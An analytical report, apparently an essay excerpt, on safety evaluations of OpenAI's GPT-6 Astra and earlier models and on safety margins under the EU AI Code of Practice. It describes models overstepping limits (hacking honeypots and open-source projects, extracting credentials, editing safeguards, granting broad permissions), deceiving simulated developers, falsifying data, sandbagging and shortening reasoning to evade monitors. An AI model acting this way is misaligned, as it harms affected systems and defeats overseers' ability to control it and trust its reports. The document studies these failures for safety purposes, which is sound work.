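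According to OpenAI, the task prompt named the simulated networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. AISI had switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It didn't intend for them to attack anything on the internet, but they sometimes did. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI responded by building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring.

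### A test built from the incident

OpenAI used the Hugging Face incident to design a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in the equipment surrounding the test. Reaching this honeypot took real effort, but less than solving the assigned problem. A well-behaved model should leave it alone no matter how often its legitimate attempts fail.

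OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The system card gives a higher figure for Sol, 55.4%, at maximum reasoning effort. A footnote to the announcement describes its scores as the maximum at any effort level, which would explain the lower figure if OpenAI means each model's best result, in this case its lowest rate. Astra solved only 1.3% of the assigned problems, so it nearly always failed but did not cheat.

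Other tests showed large improvements too.

| Situation | Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assigned hacking problem is extremely hard | Attacking the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| A second model has just blocked an action as unsafe | Retrying it or getting round the block | 5% | 0% |
| A workplace system has refused access or given a warning | Finding another way to do the same thing | 64% | 19% |
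| A simulated message board urges the agent to act improperly | Following the instructions on it | 52% | 0% |

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, said in remarks quoted by Transformer that a fall from a high rate to about zero on specific misbehaviours seemed "indicative of whack-a-mole". On this view, OpenAI had suppressed particular faults without removing the drives behind them.

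Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a partial answer to the system card. It had not built honeypot environments to train Astra for this test, though its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It built the tests involving blocked actions and workplace warnings after it had finished training Astra. Astra therefore can't have learned the answers to those tests, and its better scores are some evidence that the training carried over to new situations.

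Greenblatt's worry still applies in a weaker form. OpenAI designed the honeypot test around a failure of its earlier models, so Sol was likely to do badly, and almost any training change aimed at reducing unauthorised actions would look good by comparison. The test also covers only two planted services, and OpenAI accepts that it gives limited evidence about other tasks. On the workplace warnings, where the restrictions were more varied, Astra still looked for a way round them in nearly a fifth of runs.

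Part of Astra's advantage also disappears when the operator gives good instructions. In simulated office software, full of ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, Sol produced an unintended outcome in 18.8% of tasks and Astra in 3.4%. OpenAI then gave both models the written policy its products use by default, which covers when to ask the user for approval. Sol's rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%, reducing the ratio between them from 5.5 to 2.7. A buyer who already used such a policy would therefore gain less from Astra than one who did not.

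### A forecast from 54,218 coding tasks

These tests are designed to provoke misconduct, so they can't show how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary work. To estimate that, OpenAI again used deployment simulation, replaying 54,218 of its staff's Codex tasks with each model and simulated tools. On the monitor's scale of 0 to 4, severity 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

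Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received a flag at severity 4. If the flags are roughly independent, and counting only sampling error, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference. At Astra's rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags at severity 3 or above.

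OpenAI describes four of Astra's severe cases:

- While investigating duplicate notifications, it extracted a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.
- When a safeguard blocked an emergency release of unreviewed code, it changed the safeguard to allow an exception.
- After a system refused to let it add test users, it wrote them directly into the database.
- When setting up an automated helper, it gave the helper far broader permissions than the job needed and turned off approval for individual actions.

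In all four cases, Astra was trying to do what the user had asked, but did something without permission along the way. Milder flags, at severity 1 or 2, fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. But flags for searching for credentials became more common, so a company worried mainly about its passwords could have reason to expect worse behavior from Astra despite the lower total.

As with GPT-5.5, OpenAI considers the results a better guide to its internal use than to public use. The simulation also could not reproduce what happened in July, because it replaced only the last turn of each task, whereas the July agents failed repeatedly, found each other and acted together. OpenAI had noticed one user's agents communicating with each other inside Codex, but none of the system card's measurements of agent-to-agent contact captures this.

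### AISI's simulation of its own incident

AISI tested Astra in a situation much closer to the one that had gone wrong. The model faced a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The internet was simulated, and other language models produced all the tool responses. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

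Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's report on AISI's post of 28 September. The targets were open-source projects outside the challenge. Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

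The system card, published 25 days earlier, gives a much lower figure from AISI's work, with Astra showing the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%). The gap is too large to be chance, since a sample of that size would normally come within about three percentage points of the true rate. A stricter definition can't explain it either, because counting only completed attacks should lower the figure, and the later figure is higher. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the later result probably comes from a different set of runs or scenarios. Neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains the difference, so even the basic rate a forecaster would start from is uncertain by a factor of about 2.4.

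The wording of the instructions mattered far more. The original prompt had no instruction about whether internet access was allowed. When AISI edited it to disallow access more explicitly, Astra's attack rate fell from 12.0% to 0.4% (2 of 500). A change of a few words had also affected Grok's conduct in July 2025, in that case for the worse.

Astra's reasoning showed that it had often thought about the limits of its task before exceeding them. In a subset of runs likely to go wrong, it considered those limits every time. It often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated messages. The automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, so a test that rewarded models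 for asking would have ranked Astra first.

AISI also tested Astra for sabotage of AI safety research in a simulated AI company and found none. Like OpenAI's tests, this one covers a narrow range of misconduct.

### How Astra can be both better and worse than Sol

| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's supply-chain simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | The hardest ExploitGym problems | A simulated hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed |
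| Forbidden target | Planted services in the test equipment | Open-source projects on a simulated internet |
| Instructions | The limit was implicit | No mention of internet access in one version, a more explicit ban in another |
| Safeguards | No production cyber safeguards | Cyber classifiers off |
| What the rate counts | Substantial attacks on the honeypot | Completed supply-chain attacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% or 55.4% | 6.3% |
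| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% in the later account |

The difference in targets may explain why the ranking reversed, since the safeguards were similar. Astra may have learned in training to leave test equipment alone without learning the broader rule OpenAI wanted, to attack nothing outside the assigned task. In that case, both results would be accurate, but neither would predict the other well. Sol's rates also differ by a factor of about eight between the two tests, so a developer can't measure either model's tendency to exceed its scope once and apply the result everywhere.

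Skill probably contributed as well. The chance of a completed attack is

$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{started}) \times P(\text{completed} \mid \text{started})$$

and a more capable model raises the second factor even if it starts attacks no more often. The security company Irregular found that success on the easy challenges in its FrontierCyber suite rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra, as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports. That is a factor of 4.5, close to the factor of 4.6 between the two models in AISI's simulation. The match may be a coincidence. On medium challenges the factor was only 2, and language models that invent tool responses may let a clumsy attack succeed. AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, so the difference isn't confined to finishing what it started.

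The remaining explanation is that Astra thought the AISI environment was fake. Its reasoning often considered that possibility and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting against it. This explanation is therefore reassuring only if Astra can reliably tell when its environment is real.

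### Forecasting a model that suspects a test

A model that knows it is being tested may misbehave less, but it may also misbehave more if it recognises a toy environment and is careless because it expects no consequences. The honeypot result could therefore be too low if Astra recognised a test of its conduct, and AISI's result could be too high if Astra recognised a simulation.

Astra showed awareness of being tested much more often than earlier models did. In the simulated Codex tasks, its reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. In GPT-5.2's chat simulation, awareness had been no more common than in real use. OpenAI places more weight on a different check, in which Sol compared the real and simulated versions of a task and picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, not far from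 the 50% expected by chance. But this check only measures how well Sol can detect the simulation, and Astra may be better at it.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Apollo judged that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the testing time was short and Astra often showed awareness of being evaluated. Its reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest.

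A short calculation shows when awareness ruins a forecast. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be its misbehaviour rates with and without that recognition. The test measures

$$r_{\text{test}} = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

and the forecaster wants $r_0$. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises the test, so that $r_1 = 0$ and

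$$r_0 = \frac{r_{\text{test}}}{1-a}$$

If Astra recognised half of Apollo's runs as tests, its true rate of falsification would be at most 0.34%, still about a hundred times lower than Sol's. If it recognised 99% of them and usually didn't write this down, the true rate could be 17%. Awareness that a model states openly therefore does little harm to a forecast, because the forecaster can correct for it, but when the awareness is unstated, the forecaster doesn't know how much to correct, and the correction could be almost any size.

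This is why Astra's less informative reasoning matters. AISI found that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Some of those problems may have been in Astra's training data. Astra also followed instructions about what its reasoning should look like in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk, as instructed, and still answered an unrelated question correctly.

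The same weakness affects the Codex forecast, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour there by reading the model's reasoning. If the monitor detects a share $d_A$ of Astra's severe cases and $d_S$ of Sol's, the ratio of their true rates is

$$\frac{r_A}{r_S} = \frac{34}{73} \times \frac{d_S}{d_A}$$

The two models would misbehave equally often if the monitor were 47% as likely to catch a case from Astra as one from Sol. For instance, it might catch 90% of Sol's cases and 42% of Astra's.

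A drop that large seems unlikely for conspicuous actions. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the honeypot and had monitors look for the attack. A monitor that could read only Astra's reasoning caught every attack at first. When one added message told Astra about this monitor, Astra's reasoning became much shorter, some successful attacks contained no reasoning, and the monitor missed many attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack. OpenAI's monitors did badly at detecting misconduct that leaves little trace, especially sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). On a set of software tasks, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught 2.1% of sandbagging cases when Astra had instructions to avoid detection. OpenAI concedes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

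Those results come mostly from experiments in which OpenAI told Astra to hide something, so they show that Astra is able to hide things but not that it does so without being told. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can conceal long, complex reasoning inside ordinary text.

The simulated coding tasks are probably the best evidence that Astra improved on Sol. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. If the original result were due only to Astra recognising tests without saying so, it would have had to recognise more than half of the tasks as tests and behave perfectly in all of those. That's possible, but the zero on the honeypot test can be discounted on a weaker assumption, because Astra's reasoning there often considered whether the task was impossible on purpose.

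OpenAI published Apollo's judgement in its system card and didn't dispute it. Its clarifications of 9 September added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI still considers the improvement across several kinds of test some evidence of generalisation, and at launch it called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment as the primary protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

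Transformer called the launch irresponsible, arguing that OpenAI knew its most important evidence was questionable. Some OpenAI researchers were also uneasy. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring there, said he was very worried that Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promised not to scale further if the ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level. He didn't specify the level, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Astra came to it.

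### The release that OpenAI stopped

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to doubts that existing safeguards would be enough for future models.

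In April 2025 OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o because it did well on standard tests and testers' unease was vague. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the company had a test for the behaviour in question and stopped a commercially important launch because of a bad result. Unlike the later fall in flattery, this is evidence that OpenAI's release checks have some influence on what it launches.

It's harder to tell whether the forecast behind the decision was accurate. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the scores, so outsiders can't compare GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released even though it also left its authorised scope in AISI's simulation. And because OpenAI stopped the launch, nobody can check the forecast against public use. The same is true of any forecast that prevents a release, so a company's record of scored forecasts will tend to omit the models it worried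 about most.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. AISI had tested a pre-release version, and OpenAI says the released version has stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI's results, published on 1 December, cover what the models can do when told to attack, not whether they exceed their instructions. Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to remain difficult for much longer.

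Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December a configuration error in the simulated network gave the models a better starting position than AISI had planned. The error did no harm outside the simulation. But it was the same sort of mistake that had left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet, and it came after AISI had spent months tightening its controls.

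There is much less evidence about these models in actual use. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened files that weren't public. Help Net Security, which reported the break-in, doesn't identify the model. The incident shows that such failures happen in real systems, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often.

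OpenAI does not appear to have compared its Codex forecast for Astra with what Astra later did. It should have much of the data, because it monitors all of Astra's tool use by staff and customers. Scoring the forecast on staff use would be the fairer test, since the simulation drew on staff tasks. Scoring it on customer use as well would show how much accuracy the forecast loses when deployment conditions change.

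## The safety margin in the EU's code of practice, and whether engineering margins carry over to AI

Tests by OpenAI and AISI gave very different figures for how often GPT-6 Astra exceeds its authority. A developer with such uncertain figures still has to decide whether to release the model. It can allow for the uncertainty by keeping a safety margin between the estimated risk and the highest risk it considers acceptable. Companies that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) have committed to doing this. Safety margins come from engineering, where they have long worked well for beams and cables. They carry over fairly well to common faults in ordinary use of AI, but poorly to the attacks and loss of control that the Code is mainly meant to prevent.

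### What signatories have promised

The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, and its drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. For each model, the developer must analyse at least four risks: that it helps people make weapons of mass destruction, that it enables large cyberattacks, that people lose control of it, and that someone uses it to manipulate large numbers of people. The developer sets measurable tiers for these risks, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

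The safety margin appears in Measure 4.1. In the official English wording, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, signatories apply their criteria to each risk "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" of:

- the sources of the risk, for example "capability improvements after the time of assessment"
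- the assessments, for example "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments"
- the safeguards, which someone might circumvent, deactivate or subvert.

Under-elicitation means that testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. "Historical accuracy" means how accurate earlier assessments turned out to be, which a developer can know only if it has scored them. OpenAI's scored forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the kind of record a developer would need.

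Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. They also send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. The report must describe the safety margins, the foreseeable conditions in which the case for release would no longer hold, the model's behaviour specification and system prompt, and how the company expects people to use the model. The AI Office should therefore learn about both the training principles and the deployment conditions.

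The Code sets no number for the margin and no formula for calculating one. It even lets signatories express a risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". A company can't calculate a ratio from such labels, so it can leave a margin only by acting early, for instance by applying the safeguards for the next tier before the model reaches it. That may be sensible, but it leaves a margin of unknown size.

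### Legal standing and what outsiders can see

The Code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet binding obligations in the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, says that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Its list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of easier compliance on the matters that chapter covers.

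The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may also show compliance with the Act in other ways. It gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could start to enforce the rules, for example by demanding information or recalling a model. Adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, according to the Code's stated objectives, which are reproduced in the institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

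Outsiders can learn little about how signatories apply the margin. Companies send the details to the AI Office. They have to publish a version of their Model Report only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, and that version needs only high-level descriptions. The companies' general policies are also of limited help. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared several of these policies with the Code's rule on when to proceed, but the OpenAI and Anthropic versions it used dated from April and May 2025, before the Code was final. Some companies have applied safeguards against dangers they couldn't rule out, which has a similar effect to a margin but doesn't specify how large the margin is.

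METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a policy based on the Code might look like. Its summary calls for "appropriate safety margins" that depend on the level of uncertainty, but again gives no number. METR offers the draft as a template and doesn't claim that it would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

### Where engineers' factors come from

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) defines a system's safety factor as the largest load it can bear without failing divided by the load it was designed for, and its safety margin as the difference between those two loads. A bridge beam that was designed for 10 tonnes and can bear up to 30 tonnes has a safety factor of 3 and a safety margin of 20 tonnes.

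To choose a safety factor, engineers load samples of the material until they break and measure how much the results vary. They also study the traffic a bridge will carry, and allow for corrosion, poor workmanship and errors in their own formulas. They may later raise the factor after a collapse, or lower it after decades without one. Aircraft structures typically have a factor of 1.5, because extra metal increases fuel use and manufacturers test and inspect thoroughly. Lift cables have factors of around 10 because they wear out and carry people.

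The factor alone doesn't show how safe a beam is. Suppose strength and load each vary according to a bell curve, with averages $\mu_S$ and $\mu_L$ and standard deviations $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_L$. The chance that the load exceeds the strength is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\mu_S - \mu_L}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_L^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The table applies this to three invented beams, each with an average load of 10 tonnes.

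| Average strength (tonnes) | Standard deviation of strength | Standard deviation of load | Safety factor | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2 | 3 | about 1 in 70 million |
| 30 | 9 | 4 | 3 | about 1 in 47 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 | about 1 in a trillion |

The beam with the smallest factor is by far the safest, because its strength and load hardly vary. This is one reason many structural codes moved to probabilistic design. Code writers set a target for the chance of failure, then choose separate factors for loads and materials that should achieve it. The very small probabilities are accurate only if the bell curve holds far beyond anything engineers have observed, so they are better for comparing designs than for predicting how many bridges will fall.

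Nuclear regulation changed in a similar way. The United States used to require reactor operators to make prescribed pessimistic assumptions when they calculated whether emergency cooling would keep the fuel from overheating. In 1988 its Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to accept realistic calculations if operators also estimated how uncertain the results were. Combining pessimistic assumptions had made it hard to see how a reactor would actually behave in an accident, which operators need to know to respond well.

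### Which AI risks resemble a loaded beam

The beam calculation works because load and strength are both measured as weights, engineers know roughly how much each varies, a heavier load makes failure more likely, and nobody is searching for the beam's weakest spot. Few AI risks meet all these conditions.

| AI risk | Load and strength on one scale | Known variation | Failure grows with load | No opponent |
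|---|---|---|---|---|
| More flagged cases than staff can review | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Common faults in ordinary chat | Yes, once someone sets a limit | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Dangerous capabilities | Roughly | Poorly | Roughly | No |
| Deliberate misuse | Only as attackers' effort | Poorly | Up to a point | No |
| Hidden triggers | No | No | No | Not always |
| Agents acting together | No | No | Abruptly | Mostly |

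The workload of human reviewers is the closest match. OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks implied about 630 severe flags per million tasks with GPT-6 Astra. A company that expected a million such tasks a week and had enough staff to read 1,900 flags a week would have a safety factor of 3 in the ordinary engineering sense. It could use counts from previous weeks to estimate how much the number of flags varies.

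Common faults in chat also come close, but someone has to decide what rate is acceptable. In mature fields, an engineer can often look up such a limit in a technical standard. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems*, point out that this isn't possible for general-purpose AI. They argue that the moral part of the decision should reflect what society finds acceptable, and that a developer's engineers and managers shouldn't make it alone. What society accepts can also differ widely between technologies, and Varshney and Alemzadeh note that people tolerate far more deaths from cars than from commercial aircraft. The Code leaves the signatory to propose both the limit and the margin, so a company could adopt a large margin below a very lenient limit.

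Capability tests provide an imperfect scale for a safety margin. METR's template suggests a tier for models that succeed half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A developer that wanted a safety factor of 2 could apply the tier's safeguards once a model succeeded half the time on four-hour challenges. But that model isn't known to be half as dangerous as one at the eight-hour level, so a factor of 2 on the test can't be assumed to halve the risk.

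This scale is still useful for the Code's concern about improvement after the assessment. If better tools and prompting double the length of task a released model can handle every T months, a margin of M lasts for

$$t = T\log_2 M$$

months. With an invented doubling time of six months, a factor of 2 would last six months and a factor of 4 a year. The Code generally requires an updated Model Report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, so a developer could choose a margin large enough to last until the next one. It would need to know T, and a new tool could use up the whole margin in a day.

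Attackers are a bigger problem. Suppose a harmful prompt succeeds once in 60 attempts, and the developer adds a safety factor of 10 by reducing this to once in 600. An attacker who tries 200 times now succeeds with a probability of 28% instead of 97%, but 2,000 attempts bring it back to 96%. If attackers can easily make that many attempts, the factor of 10 adds very little protection. Limiting the attempts per account might protect people better than reducing the success rate further, though attackers can open more accounts.

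Security engineers deal with this partly by specifying the attacker. For the theft of models, the Code describes outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. This works a little like a design load, because a developer could hire a team with three times that budget to try to break in. But real attackers choose their own route. If $s_i$ is the effort needed to get in by route i, the system's strength is

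$$S = \min_i s_i$$

A factor of 3 on every route the testers tried doesn't help if there is an easier one that they missed.

Some failures don't grow with load. Betley's team trained models to respond to a trigger phrase, and asking those models more or harder ordinary questions would not have brought them any closer to failure. Rewording one question raised Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers from about one in a million to 19%, a factor of roughly 190,000. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 agents joined the attack, while the earlier calculation, which treated them as independent, gave about one. A margin wide enough to cover errors this large would rule out almost every release.

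### Safety reserves in machine learning

Varshney and Alemzadeh have a more exact way to carry margins over to machine learning. They define safety as reducing both risk, where the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty, where they aren't. Let θ stand for whatever the developer doesn't know about the conditions of use, such as which kinds of people will use the model. Let $R(h,\theta)$ be the expected harm from model h under those conditions, and $R^*(\theta)$ the lowest harm that any available model could achieve if the developer knew θ. The counterpart of a safety factor is to choose the model h that minimises

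$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}$$

and the counterpart of a safety margin is to minimise

$$\max_\theta \big(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big)$$

Both select the model whose worst case is closest to the best result anyone could have achieved. But they can select different models, as an invented example with two models shows.

| Conditions | Lowest achievable harm rate | Model A | Model B |
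|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar users | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Unfamiliar users | 4% | 5% | 8% |

Model A's worst ratio is 3, with familiar users, and model B's is 2, with unfamiliar ones, so B looks better by ratio. A looks better by difference, because its worst difference is 1 percentage point and B's is 4. For most harms A seems the better choice, because B injures three more people in every hundred when conditions are bad, while A's high ratio comes from a very low rate. A developer who copies the engineer's ratio without considering this could choose the more harmful model.

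The ratio makes more sense for fairness, which depends on how the harm to one group compares with the harm to others. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest limiting the expected harm to a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, to 5/4 of the harm to everyone else. They take the number from the four-fifths rule used in studies of discrimination.

Neither formula can show whether the harm is acceptable, which is the Code's concern. A model could be as good as any available and still be too dangerous to release. The maximum also covers only the values of θ that someone thought to include. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn of a similar problem with a model's confidence in its own answers. Programs that sort cases into classes often treat a case far from the boundary between two classes as safe. This is reasonable where training data is plentiful, but where there is none, the boundary is little more than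 a guess, so the distance from it means almost nothing.

Margins are one of four engineering strategies they discuss. The others are to leave the hazard out, as in an airship without hydrogen, to make the system fail safely, as a fuse does, and to add procedures such as audits. Some of these may suit AI agents better than margins do because they depend less on a forecast. An agent without any connection to the internet can't attack an outside company directly, whatever its propensities. But the isolation has to work, and in 2026 configuration errors made it possible to get out of several test environments.

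### A margin on the GPT-5.4 forecasts

OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show various faults by replaying earlier conversations with the new model. These forecasts can be used to check how a safety factor would have worked on common faults. Suppose the company had multiplied each forecast by a fixed factor and treated the result as an upper limit. The limit would have held if the rate that Williams and colleagues later observed did not exceed it. The last column applies the same factor to GPT-5.2's observed rate, assuming that GPT-5.4's rate would be the same.

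| Factor | Content categories covered (of 11) | Honesty and diligence categories covered (of 9) | All categories covered (of 20) | Covered when assuming no change (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 17 | 17 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 | 19 | 19 |
| 6 | 11 | 8 | 19 | 20 |
| 22 | 11 | 9 | 20 | 20 |

Doubling would have been enough in eight of the nine content categories that OpenAI's difficult prompts also covered. The ninth, extremism, needed a factor of about 3.5. Emotional reliance, a content category outside those nine, needed a factor of about 3, and calculator hacking needed a factor of 21.

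The simulation and the no-change assumption would have needed about the same factor to cover most categories. To cover all of them, the simulation would have needed a much larger factor than the no-change assumption, because one of its forecasts was very bad. So a better forecasting method doesn't automatically permit a smaller margin, since the margin depends more on the method's worst errors than on its typical ones.

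OpenAI could have based the safety factor on experience, as engineers do. Williams and colleagues also report 18 retrospective forecasts, for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in the same nine content categories. The worst underestimate was for GPT-5.2's help with violent crime, where the observed rate was 24.9 and the forecast was 6.2, a factor of 4. If the company had calculated these errors before launching GPT-5.4 and used the worst one as its safety factor, that factor would have covered every content category.

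That success was partly luck. If all 27 errors were independent draws from the same source, the chance that the largest was among the earlier 18 would be

$$\frac{18}{18+9} = \frac{2}{3}$$

so there was one chance in three that at least one new error would exceed the factor. In reality, the errors for one model can share a cause, which makes the 18 forecasts less informative than 18 independent ones.

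The factor of 4 would also have failed for calculator hacking. OpenAI would have needed a factor of at least 21 to cover it, and applying a factor of 22 to every category would have given absurd limits. The limit for concealed uncertainty would have been about 7.5% of replies, when the observed rate was 0.25%. A company that took such limits seriously would never release anything. Using a separate factor for each category avoids this, but before the launch OpenAI had no reason to choose such a large one for calculator hacking alone.

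The test environment had caused most of the error, so repairing it made more sense. A bridge engineer would likewise replace a faulty batch of steel before doubling the thickness of every beam. But after the repair, the old errors are a less reliable guide to the new system's accuracy. A developer that keeps improving its method never builds up the long record that engineers rely on.

A multiplicative margin doesn't cover a failure that nobody has listed, because there is no forecast to multiply. Calculator hacking was such a failure before GPT-5.1, so even a 22-fold margin would have made no allowance for it. An additive margin can do slightly better, because a developer can add an allowance without a forecast. For each unlisted fault it thinks possible, OpenAI could allow about 3 cases per 100,000 replies, the rate above which it expected to find a new fault in its audit. But it wouldn't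 know how many faults to allow for or how serious they might be, and a rate that hardly matters for bad arithmetic could be disastrous for workable attack plans.

### Reasons for a large margin

The main argument for large margins is that the two kinds of mistake have unequal costs. Suppose that delaying a release costs D and that releasing a model with an unacceptable rate of some fault costs H. Releasing is worthwhile only if the chance p that the rate is too high satisfies

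$$pH < D \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < \frac{D}{H}$$

If the harm is 100 times as bad as the delay, the developer should wait unless it is at least 99% sure that the rate is acceptable.

This rule gives a safety factor if the developer knows how its errors vary. The median multiplicative error of OpenAI's forecasts was 1.5. If the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, 99% of the observed rates should be no more than about four times the forecast. If the acceptable limit is 40 cases per 100,000, the developer would release the model only if the forecast was 10 or fewer. For a milder fault, where H is only 20 times D, the factor falls to 2.7.

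The bell curve is too optimistic, however. Under it, an error as large as the one for calculator hacking has a chance of less than one in a million, yet such an error occurred among 20 forecasts. The argument that underestimating does more harm than overestimating is sound, but it makes the factor depend on the rarest errors, about which developers know least. It also doesn't require anyone to inflate the forecast. A developer can report its best estimate and account for the greater harm of underestimating when it decides what to do, which lets everyone distinguish the evidence from the caution.

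Another argument is that capability tests show only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails a task may still be capable of it, because the testers may have used poor prompts, too few attempts or the wrong tools. Users will have far more time than the testers and will find better ways to use the model. The tests therefore tend to underestimate capability, which is a good reason to add a margin above the measured level.

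Better testing can reduce the gap, and past experience can show how large the remaining margin should be. If six months of outside effort typically raised earlier models' scores from 20% to 30%, a factor of 1.5 would have some basis. Without such a record, the factor is a guess. Multiplying a score of zero also adds no margin, though zero is often the result that most needs one. The record would also mislead if a newer model underperformed on purpose, because a margin based on accidental underestimates would be far too small. OpenAI admits that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model doing this covertly. The case for a margin is also weaker for propensities, because testers often choose situations that provoke bad behaviour, so their results can overstate how often it occurs in ordinary use.

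### Cost, stacking and the incentive to exaggerate

Large margins can make a model less useful to people who mean no harm. For example, a filter for dangerous biology questions might receive a million questions, of which 100 are malicious (these numbers are again invented). A stricter setting blocks 99 of the malicious questions instead of 90, but wrongly refuses 10% of the legitimate ones instead of 1%. It therefore refuses about 90,000 more questions from students, doctors and researchers to block nine more malicious ones, or about 10,000 for each additional malicious question blocked.

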